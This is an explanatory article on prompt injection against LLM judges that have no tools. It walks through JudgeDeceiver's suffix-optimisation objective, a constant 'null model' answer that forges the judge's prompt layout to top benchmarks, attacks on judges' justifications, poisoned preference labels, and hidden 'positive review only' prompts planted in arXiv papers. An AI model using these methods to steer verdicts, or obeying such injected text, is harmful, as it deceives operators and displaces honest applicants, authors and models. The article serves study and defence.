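# Prompt injection against LLM judges that have no tools

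## What removing a judge's tools prevents and what it leaves open

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses text against stated criteria and returns a verdict, such as a score, a label, a ranking or a choice between two answers. Organisations use LLM judges because they cost less than human reviewers and can be given a new task just by changing the criteria. Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in a model's input to change what the model does or says. Judges are exposed to this attack because they have to read the text they assess, and the person who wrote it often gains from a good verdict.

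A common precaution is to remove the judge's tools so that it cannot send messages, open files or call other services. This prevents much of the damage that prompt injection does in other systems, but it does not protect the verdict, because the judge must still base it on text that someone else wrote.

### How an LLM judge works

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, write the judge as a function:

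R = P(X, C)

X is the set of samples being judged, such as an essay, a piece of code or two chatbot replies. C is the evaluation context, which holds the instructions, the criteria and sometimes a few worked examples. P is the model. R is the result, which contains the verdict (the score or label that others act on) and may also contain a written explanation. In a typical system, ordinary software pastes C and X into a single prompt, the model writes a continuation, and a parser extracts the verdict from it.

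In pointwise judging, X holds one sample and the judge gives it an absolute score, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise judging, X holds two samples and the judge picks the better one. If X holds more than two, the judge ranks them. The choice of format affects security as well as accuracy. A pairwise judge reads the attacker's sample and the rival's in the same prompt, so an injection can disparage the rival's sample as well as promote the attacker's.

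Benchmark developers use judges' verdicts to compare models. In training, a verdict can serve as the reward, which shifts the model towards whatever scores highly. Companies also use judges to approve payments or software changes, and to screen CVs or papers, where the verdict determines which ones a person sees. The text being judged is called the candidate answer. Many judges also consult evidence, such as a record or a retrieved web page, which an outsider may also have written.

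### Why instructions and data run together

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C describes a recruitment system that uses an LLM to score whether CVs meet the requirements. The developers write the scoring instructions and paste each candidate's CV into the same prompt. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. If the model obeys, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

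SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old, exploits the same kind of confusion. A visitor types database commands into a web form, and a poorly written program pastes them into its own query. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sets the structure of the query first, then supplies the visitor's text in a slot that the database engine never interprets as a command.

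An LLM has no such slot. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token from all of them together. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to grammar. SQL has formal rules that let a parser tell code from data, but natural language has no rule that separates instructions from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

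Developers can still make attacks less likely to succeed by wrapping untrusted text in markers, or by training the model to rank the operator's instructions above anything in the data. But attackers can type the markers too. In a paper that has not been peer reviewed, Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, describe an earlier test of twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could adapt to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

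In an NCSC post, David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, and that designers should reduce its likelihood and impact. To reduce the impact, the post recommends non-LLM safeguards that limit what the system can do.

### What capability restriction stops

Capability restriction limits a model's tools, network access, memory and permitted outputs. It assumes that injected text may well mislead the model and limits the harm that can result. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once a model has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. One of their patterns, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between a privileged model that plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined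 model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A judge without tools is in the same position as the quarantined model.

Suppose a company uses a judge to compare bids from suppliers, and one bid contains hidden text ordering the judge to email the rival bids to an outside address. A judge with no tools cannot send that email, call the company's payment service, or alter the files containing the other bids. If it starts each case with an empty memory, text in Monday's bid cannot affect how it judges Tuesday's. Ordinary software enforces these limits from outside the model, so they hold even when the injection works.

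A judge without tools can still leak confidential material if it writes free text. It could put the material in the address of an image link, and some displays load images automatically, which sends the material out. Restricting the judge's output to "pass" or "fail" prevents this.

Restricting a judge's capabilities works best when its verdict is only advisory. If an editor reads a submitted paper in full and forms an opinion before looking at the judge's score, an injection can put a wrong number in front of the editor but does little other harm. This arrangement tends not to last, though. An editor with 300 submissions may start to look at the score first, and then to read only the papers that scored above 6. The score then determines which papers get read, even though the judge's permissions haven't changed.

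### The verdict has to depend on the text

Write the verdict as v = J(t, u), where t is the trusted rubric and u is the untrusted text, including any evidence that outsiders wrote. Computer security has a name for the strongest promise one could make about u. Noninterference means that nothing an untrusted party supplies can affect the trusted result. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting the stored memory of LLM agents, traces the definition to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer in 1982. For a judge it would require that

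J(t, u) = J(t, u′) for every pair of texts u and u′.

A judge that met this requirement would give every essay the same mark, so attackers could not influence it, but it would be useless for grading.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) faced a milder version of this problem in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, when they worked on secrecy for agents. They found noninterference too restrictive, since it would in effect forbid an agent to write anything public after reading anything confidential. They chose a weaker property that blocks the direct flow of secret data but tolerates some indirect leakage. That compromise is reasonable for secrets, but no similar one is available for a judge, because the operator needs the judge to be influenced by the same text that may carry an injection.

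What the operator wants is for v to change with the merits of u and with nothing else. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call this Judgment Integrity and define it as follows. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data, and δ (delta) an addition to the data that is irrelevant to the task. Then

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every such δ.

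An addition counts as irrelevant if it would not change a correct reasoner's answer. For example, praise inserted into a scientific paper does not change the paper's technical contribution.

The definition is useful, but a judge that rejects every paper satisfies it perfectly, so the operator has to require accuracy separately. Access rules cannot guarantee that a judge satisfies the definition, because they can refer only to facts that software can check without understanding the text, such as who wrote a file, which program opened it, or where a value is going. Deciding whether a sentence adds to the merits of a claim requires reading and assessing the claim, and a component that could do that reliably would already be the judge the operator was looking for.

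Qu and colleagues similarly explain why protecting a judgment is harder than protecting tool calls. A designer can keep untrusted text away from the choice of tool but not from the judgment, because "it is the evidence on which the judgment depends". They review six defence systems for general agents and rate two, which try to detect injected instructions, as partly providing Judgment Integrity and the other four as not providing it. They answer the objection that Judgment Integrity is too vague to be useful by saying that defining it identifies a gap that existing defences overlook. That seems fair, though the definition doesn't tell an engineer how to achieve it.

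### Why a one-bit output is not enough

One response is to restrict the output so that little can go wrong. Costa and colleagues use this idea in FIDES, which attaches a trust label to the data an agent handles and tracks the type of each value. A yes-or-no answer can carry one bit of information, a choice from a short list can carry a little more, and free text has no fixed limit. A FIDES policy may therefore let a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text feed into an important action, on the ground that an outsider can influence it by at most one bit.

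Limiting a model's output to a few bits protects many agents. If a quarantined model reports only whether a file is an invoice, its one-bit answer can't carry a new instruction or a stolen password. But when a judge returns only pass or fail, that one bit is the verdict the attacker wants to control. The number of bits in an output depends on how many outputs are possible, not on what they are worth. Approving a $5 refund and approving a $5 million loan each take one bit. The same problem applies to decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted answer.

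*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) gives some idea of how much restricting a model's output helps. It tested models that help security staff read computer logs, parts of which an intruder can write. When the models summarised a log, one attack succeeded 96% of the time against naive defences and 38% of the time when their output was constrained. An attack succeeded if the summary left out the intrusion, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. The constraint removed most of the free wording, but the model could still select a template that made the log look harmless. The reduction is useful, but a 38% success rate would still be alarming at an approval gate.

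### The verdict borrows power from whatever acts on it

A judge without tools can still cause payments, rejections and promotions, because another program or person acts on its verdict. If a payment program pays whenever the verdict is "approve", anyone who can steer the verdict can influence payments. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a component with authority to use it on their behalf. David C describes LLMs as "inherently confusable" deputies. Removing the judge's payment tool moves the authority to pay to the program that acts on the verdict, which helps only if that program checks something besides the verdict.

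Related formal work on agents includes *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proves a noninterference theorem for programs that call LLMs. The unconditional guarantee covers plans that never endorse untrusted data, meaning they never relabel it as trusted. Endorsed data gets past the checks that would have stopped it, which is how the two successful attacks in the paper's tests worked. An automatic approval has much the same effect in practice, because it turns an untrusted claim into an instruction that the payment program treats as trustworthy.

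An invented example shows what this can cost. A shop uses a judge with no tools to decide on $200 refunds, and its payment program pays every claim the judge approves. Each day, the shop receives 20 claims that carry an injection and that the judge would otherwise correctly reject. The attack success rate is the share of these claims that the judge approves because of the injection.

- At a rate of 2%, the shop loses on average 20 × 0.02 × $200 = $80 a day.
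- At a rate of 30%, it loses 20 × 0.30 × $200 = $1,200 a day.

The two figures come to $29,200 and $438,000 a year. The judge has not sent data out, called a service or altered a file in either case, so an audit of its permissions would find nothing wrong.

The shop can limit its losses with controls applied after the judge's decision, though these don't reduce the judge's error rate. A cap on automatic refunds limits the loss to $1,000 a day, however many false claims the judge approves. At the 2% rate, though, the shop will rarely reach the cap, and on a bad day false claims may use up the money before honest customers get their refunds. The shop could instead ask a clerk to confirm each approval. If the clerk catches half of the false ones, the higher loss falls from $1,200 to $600.

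Clerks also get tired, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Costa and colleagues raise the same concern, which they call confirmation fatigue. A clerk who sees only the judge's summary of a claim will find it particularly hard to catch a wrong decision, since the injection may have shaped the summary too. It would be better to compare the claim with something the claimant could not write, such as the courier's delivery record.

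The example treats the number of attempts as fixed, which makes the lower rate look safer than it is. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, a person who filed 50 false claims would have about a 64% chance of at least one refund. Real attempts are probably not independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, in coding environments where the model did have tools. Attack success rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Had the attempts been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Repetition helped the attackers less than that, but still enough that a low single-attempt rate should not reassure a shop much.

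### What CaMeL protects

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is probably the most fully developed form of capability restriction. Tallam and Miller describe how it works in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan, while a quarantined model handles untrusted content and must return its answers in a fixed format. Every value is labeled with its source and who may access it, and the system checks those labels against a policy before each tool call. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

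These results concern actions. Narisetty and colleagues report that the CaMeL paper explicitly lists defending against attacks that change only a model's text as a non-goal, and they give the example of a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary. Tallam and Miller, who also work for a vendor, point out that CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not the agent's final output. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), untrusted content may influence what the quarantined model returns, although it cannot directly determine which privileged actions follow. Qu and colleagues give CaMeL full credit for controlling injected instructions and data flows, and none for Judgment Integrity.

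Suppose the shop in the example put its refund judge inside CaMeL as the quarantined model. Before opening the claim, the system would fix a plan to read it, ask the judge for a verdict, and pay the customer's registered account if the verdict is "approve". Injected text could not add a step to this plan or send the money to a different account, but it could still lead the judge to answer "approve". The shop would have to choose whether its policy allows payments that depend on untrusted text. If it doesn't, a person must approve every refund. If it does, the verdict determines whether the shop pays, and the losses are the ones calculated above.

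Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CaMeL, find the same limit in a case study of CV screening. In their design, a separate model scores each CV without access to the others, and the CVs are then ranked by score. Hidden text in one CV can no longer discredit other candidates, but it can still raise that CV's own rank. They remark that an applicant could achieve the same thing by sending a particularly good-looking CV. That comparison understates the problem, because a shortlist has a fixed number of places and an applicant who gets in through an injection takes one from someone who earned it.

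### Three routes to a verdict

If a judge has no tools, an attacker can target only its verdict, and can try to change it in three ways. The most direct is instruction injection, in which the attacker writes text instructing the judge to give a particular verdict, like the hidden line in the NCSC's example CV. A filter can look for such instructions, but David C warns against relying on one because attackers can rephrase them in endless ways.

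Forged context is injected text that imitates something trusted, such as a system message or the result of an earlier check. It doesn't have to contain a command. In the log experiments in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the attack that reached 96% put a fake end-of-log marker inside the log, followed by an invented final classification. The model often treated the fake marker as a real part of the prompt's structure, and its summary then leaned towards the harmless reading. Forged context depends on the model receiving the operator's text and the attacker's text as a single sequence of tokens, in which a real marker and a copy can look alike.

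The remaining route is persuasion, where content moves the verdict without improving the merits or giving a command. An invented citation is one example. Qu and colleagues describe another, a submitted paper that includes a sentence about how highly leading experts regard it. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still have to decide how much of the data to believe. Training against injected instructions therefore doesn't guarantee protection against persuasion, even where it works well against the instructions themselves.

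Some job applicants already try to influence screening with hidden text that contains no commands. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections in roughly 1% of them. More than 90% of the injected passages contained no explicit instruction, only material such as lists of skills or fabricated experience, in type too small to see or in the same colour as the page. Some of this text was probably meant for older software that matches keywords, since one of the two sets of CVs covers six and a half years. The count excludes false claims made in visible text, because the detectors looked only for text that a human reader would miss.

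## JudgeDeceiver: a candidate answer optimised to win

The applicants who hid text in their CVs had to guess what wording would influence a screening model. An attacker who can run a copy of the judge can automate the guessing with software that tries thousands of wordings and keeps the ones that shift the verdict. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents such a search, called JudgeDeceiver.

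The JudgeDeceiver paper presents its attack as the first optimisation-based prompt injection attack on LLM judges. Whether it was first depends a little on definitions, since Al Masoud and colleagues list it alongside a study from the same year by Raina and colleagues, who searched for short phrases that inflate the score of any answer containing them. The judges that JudgeDeceiver defeated are now several generations old, so its success rates are out of date. The method is still worth studying in detail because it shows how an attacker can beat rival answers without seeing them.

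### What the attacker knows

JudgeDeceiver targets judges that pick the best of several candidate answers to a question. The judge's prompt contains the judging instructions, then the question and the labelled answers, then the instructions again. Developers call this repetition the sandwich defence because the trusted instructions surround the untrusted text. The judge replies with a fixed sentence that names the winner and gives no explanation.

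The attacker writes one of the candidate answers. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the question, the judging instructions and the model, and that the model is open, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The attacker does not know what the rival answers say, how many there are, or where the attacker's answer will appear in the list.

These assumptions suit a public leaderboard, whose organisers may publish their instructions so that others can check the results. They fit less well when a company screens bids with a private prompt. Shi and colleagues argue that open models are becoming more attractive as judges because commercial ones bring high costs, delays and privacy concerns.

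### Shadow candidates

The attacker doesn't have the rival answers, so they generate substitutes, which Shi and colleagues call shadow candidates. Shi and colleagues wrote a short request for a concise and accurate answer, had GPT-4 rephrase it in four ways, and used the five versions to collect five different answers to each question from a publicly available model. The attacker mixes a few of these with their own answer to make a practice list, then looks for added text that makes their answer win on many such lists, since text that beats a varied set of substitutes will probably beat the real rivals too.

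Against Mistral-7B, text optimised on practice lists of four answers won at least 98% of the time when the real list had two, three or four answers, but only 79% of the time when it had five. Optimising on lists of five raised the 79% to at least 99%, but took more computing time and memory.

### The three-part objective

Let δ be the added text, a suffix of 20 tokens in the main experiments. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises the following loss, summed over the practice lists:

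L(δ) = L_aligned + α · L_enhancement + β · L_perplexity

The weights α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

L_aligned measures how far the judge is from producing the target verdict. It equals −log P(o), where o is the full sentence declaring the attacker's answer the winner and P(o) is the probability that the judge writes it. The loss is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%.

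L_enhancement equals −log P(t), where t is just the label of the attacker's answer, such as the letter "b". The rest of the target sentence is the same whichever answer wins, so this term focuses the search on the token that decides the outcome. The attacker also sums the losses over every position their answer could take, so a suffix scores well only if the answer wins from all of them. This matters because judges often favour a particular position, and careful operators run each comparison twice with the order swapped.

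L_perplexity makes the suffix read more like natural text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage, and some filters block passages that score too high. L_perplexity is the average of −log P over the suffix's tokens, each predicted from the text before it. One suffix optimised without this term was a jumble of symbols and code fragments. Adding the term produced mostly ordinary words, but they did not form a grammatical sentence, and a person reading the answer would probably notice something odd.

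The search starts from a suffix that repeats the word "correct" 20 times. At each step, the software computes a gradient, which estimates how replacing each token would change the loss. It shortlists the most promising replacements, tries a random sample of them on the judge, and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. Once the suffix wins from every position on one practice list, the software adds another list. The search stops after at most 600 steps. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so the attack needs an open judge.

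Shi and colleagues removed each term of the objective in turn, using one MT-Bench question and Mistral-7B. With the full objective, the attack won 97% of comparisons. Success fell to 87% without L_aligned and to 84% without L_enhancement. It rose to 98% without L_perplexity, so making the suffix look more natural lowered success by only one percentage point.

### Success rates on four open judges

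The main experiments used four small open models as judges and ten questions from each of two benchmarks, MT-Bench and LLMBar. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote a range of wrong or absurd answers, and the researchers used the worst as the attacker's answer. For a question about which way a pole's shadow points just after sunrise, the attacker's answer was that it points towards the moon. The competing answers were 50 good ones per question, chosen from the output of ten models.

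Shi and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of all comparisons that the bad answer wins, averaged over both answer orders. This includes comparisons it would have won without the injection. The table gives their MT-Bench results alongside the bad answer's win rate without the injection.

| Judge | Bad answer wins, nothing injected | Best hand-written injection | JudgeDeceiver | JudgeDeceiver wins in both orders |
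|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.8% | 16.3% | 90.8% | 83.4% |
| Openchat-3.5 | 0.5% | 9.6% | 89.2% | 79.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.0% | 40.2% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.6% | 13.4% | 97.6% | 95.6% |

The LLMBar results were similar, with JudgeDeceiver winning between 88.0% and 98.1% of comparisons.

Even without an attack, Llama-2-7B was a poor judge, picking the absurd answer in 31% of comparisons. If all of those verdicts stayed wrong under attack, the best hand-written injection reversed about 13% of the correct verdicts, while JudgeDeceiver reversed about 98%. The difference in definitions therefore hardly affects JudgeDeceiver's result, but it makes the hand-written injection look about three times as strong as it was.

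Five of the six hand-written injections gave the judge instructions, sometimes after falsely claiming that its task was already complete. Against Llama-2-7B on MT-Bench, the bad answer won less often with any of these five than with no injection. The sixth gave no instructions but praised the answer in the style of a judge explaining its choice, and it was the most effective of the six against all four judges. Shi and colleagues designed it to get round the sandwich defence. That defence reminds the judge of its task, which weakens instructions to do something else, but praise does not conflict with the task. Even so, no hand-written injection made the bad answer win in both presentation orders more than 19% of the time.

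Shi and colleagues also adapted four jailbreak attacks, which attackers normally use to make a model ignore its safety training. One of them was GCG, the source of JudgeDeceiver's token search. They optimised GCG's answers for a single comparison, with the answer in a fixed position. With Mistral-7B as the judge, these answers won 38% of MT-Bench comparisons, but only 8.6% in both orders. Because JudgeDeceiver uses the same search, most of its lead over GCG seems to come from optimising against varied rival answers in every position.

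### Search results, training labels and tool choice

Shi and colleagues then simulated three uses of a judge outside benchmarks. In LLM-powered search, the judge picks the web result that best answers a query. They chose five queries and gave the attacker a contradictory or unhelpful result for each. For a query about dealing with anxiety, the result was a page claiming that anxious people achieve more. They tested each result against 20 sets of rivals at each list size. With the suffix added, the attacker's result won at least 95% of the time on lists of three or four, and between 80% and 100% of the time on lists of five. Without the suffix, four of the five results never won.

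The researchers next tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge labels the better of two answers and developers use the labels to train another model. They took five questions from a public preference dataset and attached suffixes to answers that the dataset marks as rejected. The suffixes raised the rate at which the judge preferred those answers from 0% to between 95% and 100%. Anyone who can get such text into the data could reverse the labels that the new model learns from.

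In the last case, the judge read descriptions of software tools and chose one to handle a user's request for a list of job openings. The attacker's five tools did unrelated things, such as finding marketing agencies, but the judge chose them every time from lists of three tools and at least 80% of the time from lists of five. As with the refund judge, another component acts on the verdict, in this case by running the chosen tool.

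Each case has only five targets, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the differences from the clean figures are too large to be due to chance.

### Detectors missed most of the suffixes

Shi and colleagues tried three detectors. One of them, known-answer detection, gives a model an instruction to repeat a secret phrase and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the phrase, the detector flags the text as containing an injection that took over the model. On Mistral-7B, it missed 19 of the 20 attacked answers, probably because the suffix only shifts one choice within one task and has little effect when the model is doing a different task.

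The two other detectors measure perplexity, either over the whole answer or in windows of ten tokens. The researchers set the thresholds on clean answers to keep false alarms at or below 1%. Across the four judges and two benchmarks, whole-answer detection missed between 50% and 80% of the attacked answers, and the windowed version missed between 40% and 90%. These ranges are rough because there were only ten attacked answers per benchmark. They still show that an operator relying on a perplexity filter would miss most of the attacks, because the suffixes overlap with ordinary answers in perplexity.

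### One constant answer for every question

JudgeDeceiver promotes a bad answer to a known question. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, went further and submitted the same text in reply to every question. They call a program that does this a null model. It doesn't read the questions, so its output can answer one only by accident.

They entered null models in three benchmarks that rank chatbots automatically, with GPT-4-1106-Preview, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, as the judge. The attackers could query the judge but could not see the benchmark questions. Their best constant answer scored:

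- 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the best verified model had 57.5%. The figure is a win rate against a reference model, adjusted for answer length.
- 83.0% on Arena-Hard-Auto, also a win rate, where the best verified model had 82.6%.
- 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best verified model had 8.96.

Zheng and colleagues first used ChatGPT to help write 16 short texts, some of which claimed to meet every criterion while others ordered the judge to choose them. Each won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0. The successful answer instead imitates the layout of the judge's own prompt, so that it appears to end the real comparison and begin another one. The fake comparison contains two empty answers and a made-up task that calls for no output.

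How the forgery works depends on whether the constant answer comes first or second. When it comes second, the judge tends to treat the two empty answers as the real ones. Nothing distinguishes them, so the judge's bias towards the first answer decides the result, and the attackers have labelled that answer as their own. When the constant answer comes first, the rival's genuine answer follows the forgery and seems to disobey the made-up task. The attackers win in both orders, so swapping the answers does not expose them.

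This layout alone reached a win rate of 76.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and simplified versions reached 38.8% and 16.9%. Zheng and colleagues raised the full layout's win rate to 86.5% by adding a prefix found by random search. They changed one token at a time and kept the changes that made the judge more likely to pick the constant answer. They ran this search on questions from a different public dataset, not the benchmark's own. The length adjustment, which is meant to stop long answers from winning on length, favoured their short answer, whose unadjusted win rate was 76.9%.

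A constant answer makes the effect of an injection unusually easy to measure because the answer has no merit of its own. In most attacks, the candidate answer has some merit, so a surprising win might reflect a weakness in the rival or a real difference of opinion. Zheng and colleagues assume that human reviewers would give a constant answer no wins, which seems right, so its score comes entirely from the injected text and the habits of the judge that the text exploits. Forced choice might explain some wins on AlpacaEval, where the judge must pick a winner even when the injection has disrupted the comparison. It cannot explain the MT-Bench result, because there the judge scored one answer at a time and could have given it 1 out of 10.

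The experiment also shows that a judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how it will handle a hostile one. The organisers of these benchmarks had checked that their rankings correlated well with human preferences, but only for models whose outputs were attempts to answer the questions.

Zheng and colleagues also tested several defences. A reminder to prioritise the first instruction reduced the win rate of the forged layout from 76.8% to 62.5%, and a perplexity filter made no difference. Randomly altering 20% of the characters, by insertion or swapping, cut the win rate to almost zero. But altering as little as 1.25% also brought the win rate of honest GPT-4o answers close to zero, so no benchmark could use this defence. Keeping the judge's exact prompt secret did not help much. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, a constant answer optimised on reworded prompts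 still won 92.1% of the time on the official one.

### Attacks on the choice and on the justification

The judges JudgeDeceiver attacked gave no reasons. Many operators ask for reasons, partly in the hope that a manipulated verdict will come with a bad explanation. In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) compared attacks on the judge's choice with attacks on its justification. Their judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Falcon3-3B-Instruct, are smaller than the ones JudgeDeceiver attacked.

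Suppose the judge compares answers A and B, and the attacker appends δ to B. The Comparative Undermining Attack aims only at the choice. It looks for the δ that maximises

P(B) − P(A),

where P(B) is the probability that the judge picks B. The Justification Manipulation Attack looks for the δ that maximises

Σ P(positive words) − Σ P(negative words) + P(B).

The first two terms add up the probabilities that words such as "accurate" or "irrelevant" appear in the judge's explanation. The attack is therefore meant to make the judge write approvingly about B, but the last term also targets the judge's choice, so the two attacks partly overlap.

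Maloyan and colleagues measure success as the share of attempts in which the judge switches to the attacker's answer. The attack on the choice succeeded 31.2% of the time on Qwen and 32.4% on Falcon, and the attack on the justification succeeded 15.2% and 16.7% of the time. Hand-written suffixes succeeded about 5% of the time, and random text of the same length between 1% and 2%. Shuffling the tokens of successful suffixes reduced the rate to about 3%, so the order of the tokens also matters.

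Maloyan and colleagues also report 22.8% and 24.1% for JudgeDeceiver, far below Shi and colleagues' figures. The comparison is hard to interpret because they describe JudgeDeceiver as a set of universal templates that needs no access to the model's internals, whereas Shi and colleagues use the model's weights to optimise a separate suffix for each question. Maloyan and colleagues also used genuine chatbot answers, did not swap the order of the answers, and do not state how many comparisons they ran.

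The experiment measured only whether the verdict changed, not whether the explanations became more favourable or whether a human reader would have found them convincing. The lower success rate of the attack on justifications therefore doesn't show that explanations offer some protection.

A well-written justification does not prove that nobody has tampered with the verdict, because it is not an independent record of how the judge reached its decision. The judge produces both from the same prompt, which includes the injection. If it writes the verdict first, it then generates an explanation to fit that verdict, which a fluent model can usually do. If it writes the explanation first, the injection can shape the reasoning, and the verdict may then follow logically from bad premises.

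An explanation can still help if it makes claims a reader can check. Suppose a judge picks the answer about the shadow and the moon, with the explanation that it is "accurate and clearly reasoned". Someone who reads only that explanation won't learn that the answer is wrong. If the judge has to quote the direction the answer gives, a reader can see the mistake. But the reader then has to look at the answer itself, which is the work the operator hoped to save by using a judge.

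### How far these results reach

The strongest results depend on access that many attackers lack. A job applicant who gets one try at an unknown system, for example, has none of it. JudgeDeceiver needs the judge's weights, and both attacks in Maloyan and colleagues' study use the same kind of gradient search. Zheng and colleagues worked without weights, but they needed repeated queries and at least approximate knowledge of the judge's prompt layout.

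The samples are also narrow. JudgeDeceiver's main figures come from 20 questions and four small models, and the researchers deliberately chose terrible answers for the attack to promote. Making an absurd answer beat good ones is a demanding test in one respect, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in practice, where the attacker's answer is usually mediocre and the question may be unfamiliar.

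It is uncertain whether a suffix optimised on one model works on another. With a version of GPT-4 as the judge, suffixes optimised on Llama-3-8B won 79% of the time, while those optimised on Llama-2-7B won only 5%. Zheng and colleagues adapted the JudgeDeceiver approach to their own test and recorded a win rate of 0.0% against GPT-4. Their result is compatible with the 79% because they had to replace the gradient with random search, and they tested a single text with no useful content on questions it had not been optimised for.

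Zheng and colleagues found that their forged layout worked better on judges that were better at following instructions. Without the optimised prefix, it won 76.8% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, but only 2.9% with Llama-3-8B and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B. Adding a prefix optimised for each Llama model raised the win rate to about 95% on both.

Current large judges resist plain injected notes well. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), a note addressed to the evaluator reversed between 0.4% and 2.3% of the correct verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Operators should be careful about what they infer from these low figures, because in 2024 GPT-4 also rejected plain notes more than 99% of the time but still ranked a constant answer above every verified model on the leaderboard.

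## Hidden instructions in papers read by AI reviewers

Journals and conferences choose which papers to publish through peer review, in which other researchers write a report on each submission and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Some reviewers now give the paper to a chatbot and hand in what it writes, often against the rules. The chatbot then acts as an LLM judge, and the paper's authors benefit from a good verdict. In July 2025, journalists found instructions to such judges that some authors had hidden in their papers.

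As with the refund judge, an injection can cause harm even though the model has no tools, because it can lead a conference to accept a paper it should have rejected.

### What the searches found

Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (2025) reported hidden prompts in arXiv preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* quotes Nikkei's count of 17 articles, most of them in computer science. White text or extremely small type hid the prompts from human readers.

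The journal *Nature* separately found 18 such preprints, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Nikkei counted only the lead authors' institutions, which probably explains most of the difference.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also arrived at 18 papers, after searching arXiv for phrases typical of the prompts. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, sorted them into four types:

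- Ten papers told the model to write a positive review, and two of these also told it to leave out anything negative.
- Three told the model to recommend acceptance and supplied the reasons, such as the paper's rigour and novelty.
- Two combined both kinds of instruction.
- Three gave the model an outline for the whole review, with four strengths to praise and some trivial weaknesses to mention, such as the formatting of figures.

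An editor would probably find the last type hardest to notice, because a review that lists a few small faults looks more balanced than one that contains only praise.

Seven of the ten papers in the first group used identical wording, which Lin takes as a sign that authors copied the prompts from one another. He found no hidden prompts on four other preprint sites or in published papers on Google Scholar.

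His count is a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses prompts worded differently, and an author can include a prompt only in the copy sent to reviewers. Conference submissions are often private, so outsiders can find only the prompts that authors left in the public copy.

### How authors and organisers responded

Lin reports that some authors called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw their papers, while others defended it. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) describes an anonymous author whose paper a major conference desk-rejected, meaning that the organisers rejected it before it completed review. The author had added a hidden prompt without asking the co-authors. The conference's policies did not explicitly ban hidden prompts, and the author realised that the prompt was a problem only when the organisers cited scientific misconduct.

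The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned of the practice after it had chosen the papers for its 2025 meeting. According to ICML's *Publication Ethics* page, the organisers then found hidden prompts in a handful of accepted papers. They did not reject these papers, because the meeting was about a week away and the authors had probably made travel arrangements, but they contacted the authors and reported them to ICML's oversight committee and board. The page does not say whether any of the prompts influenced a review.

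### The claim that the prompts were traps

iAfrica reported that a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo defended the prompts as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI despite conference bans. The argument has some appeal, because a reviewer who reads the paper without AI never sees the hidden text, so the prompt affects only reviewers who break the rules. Teachers similarly hide a request for an odd word in an assignment to catch students who paste it into a chatbot.

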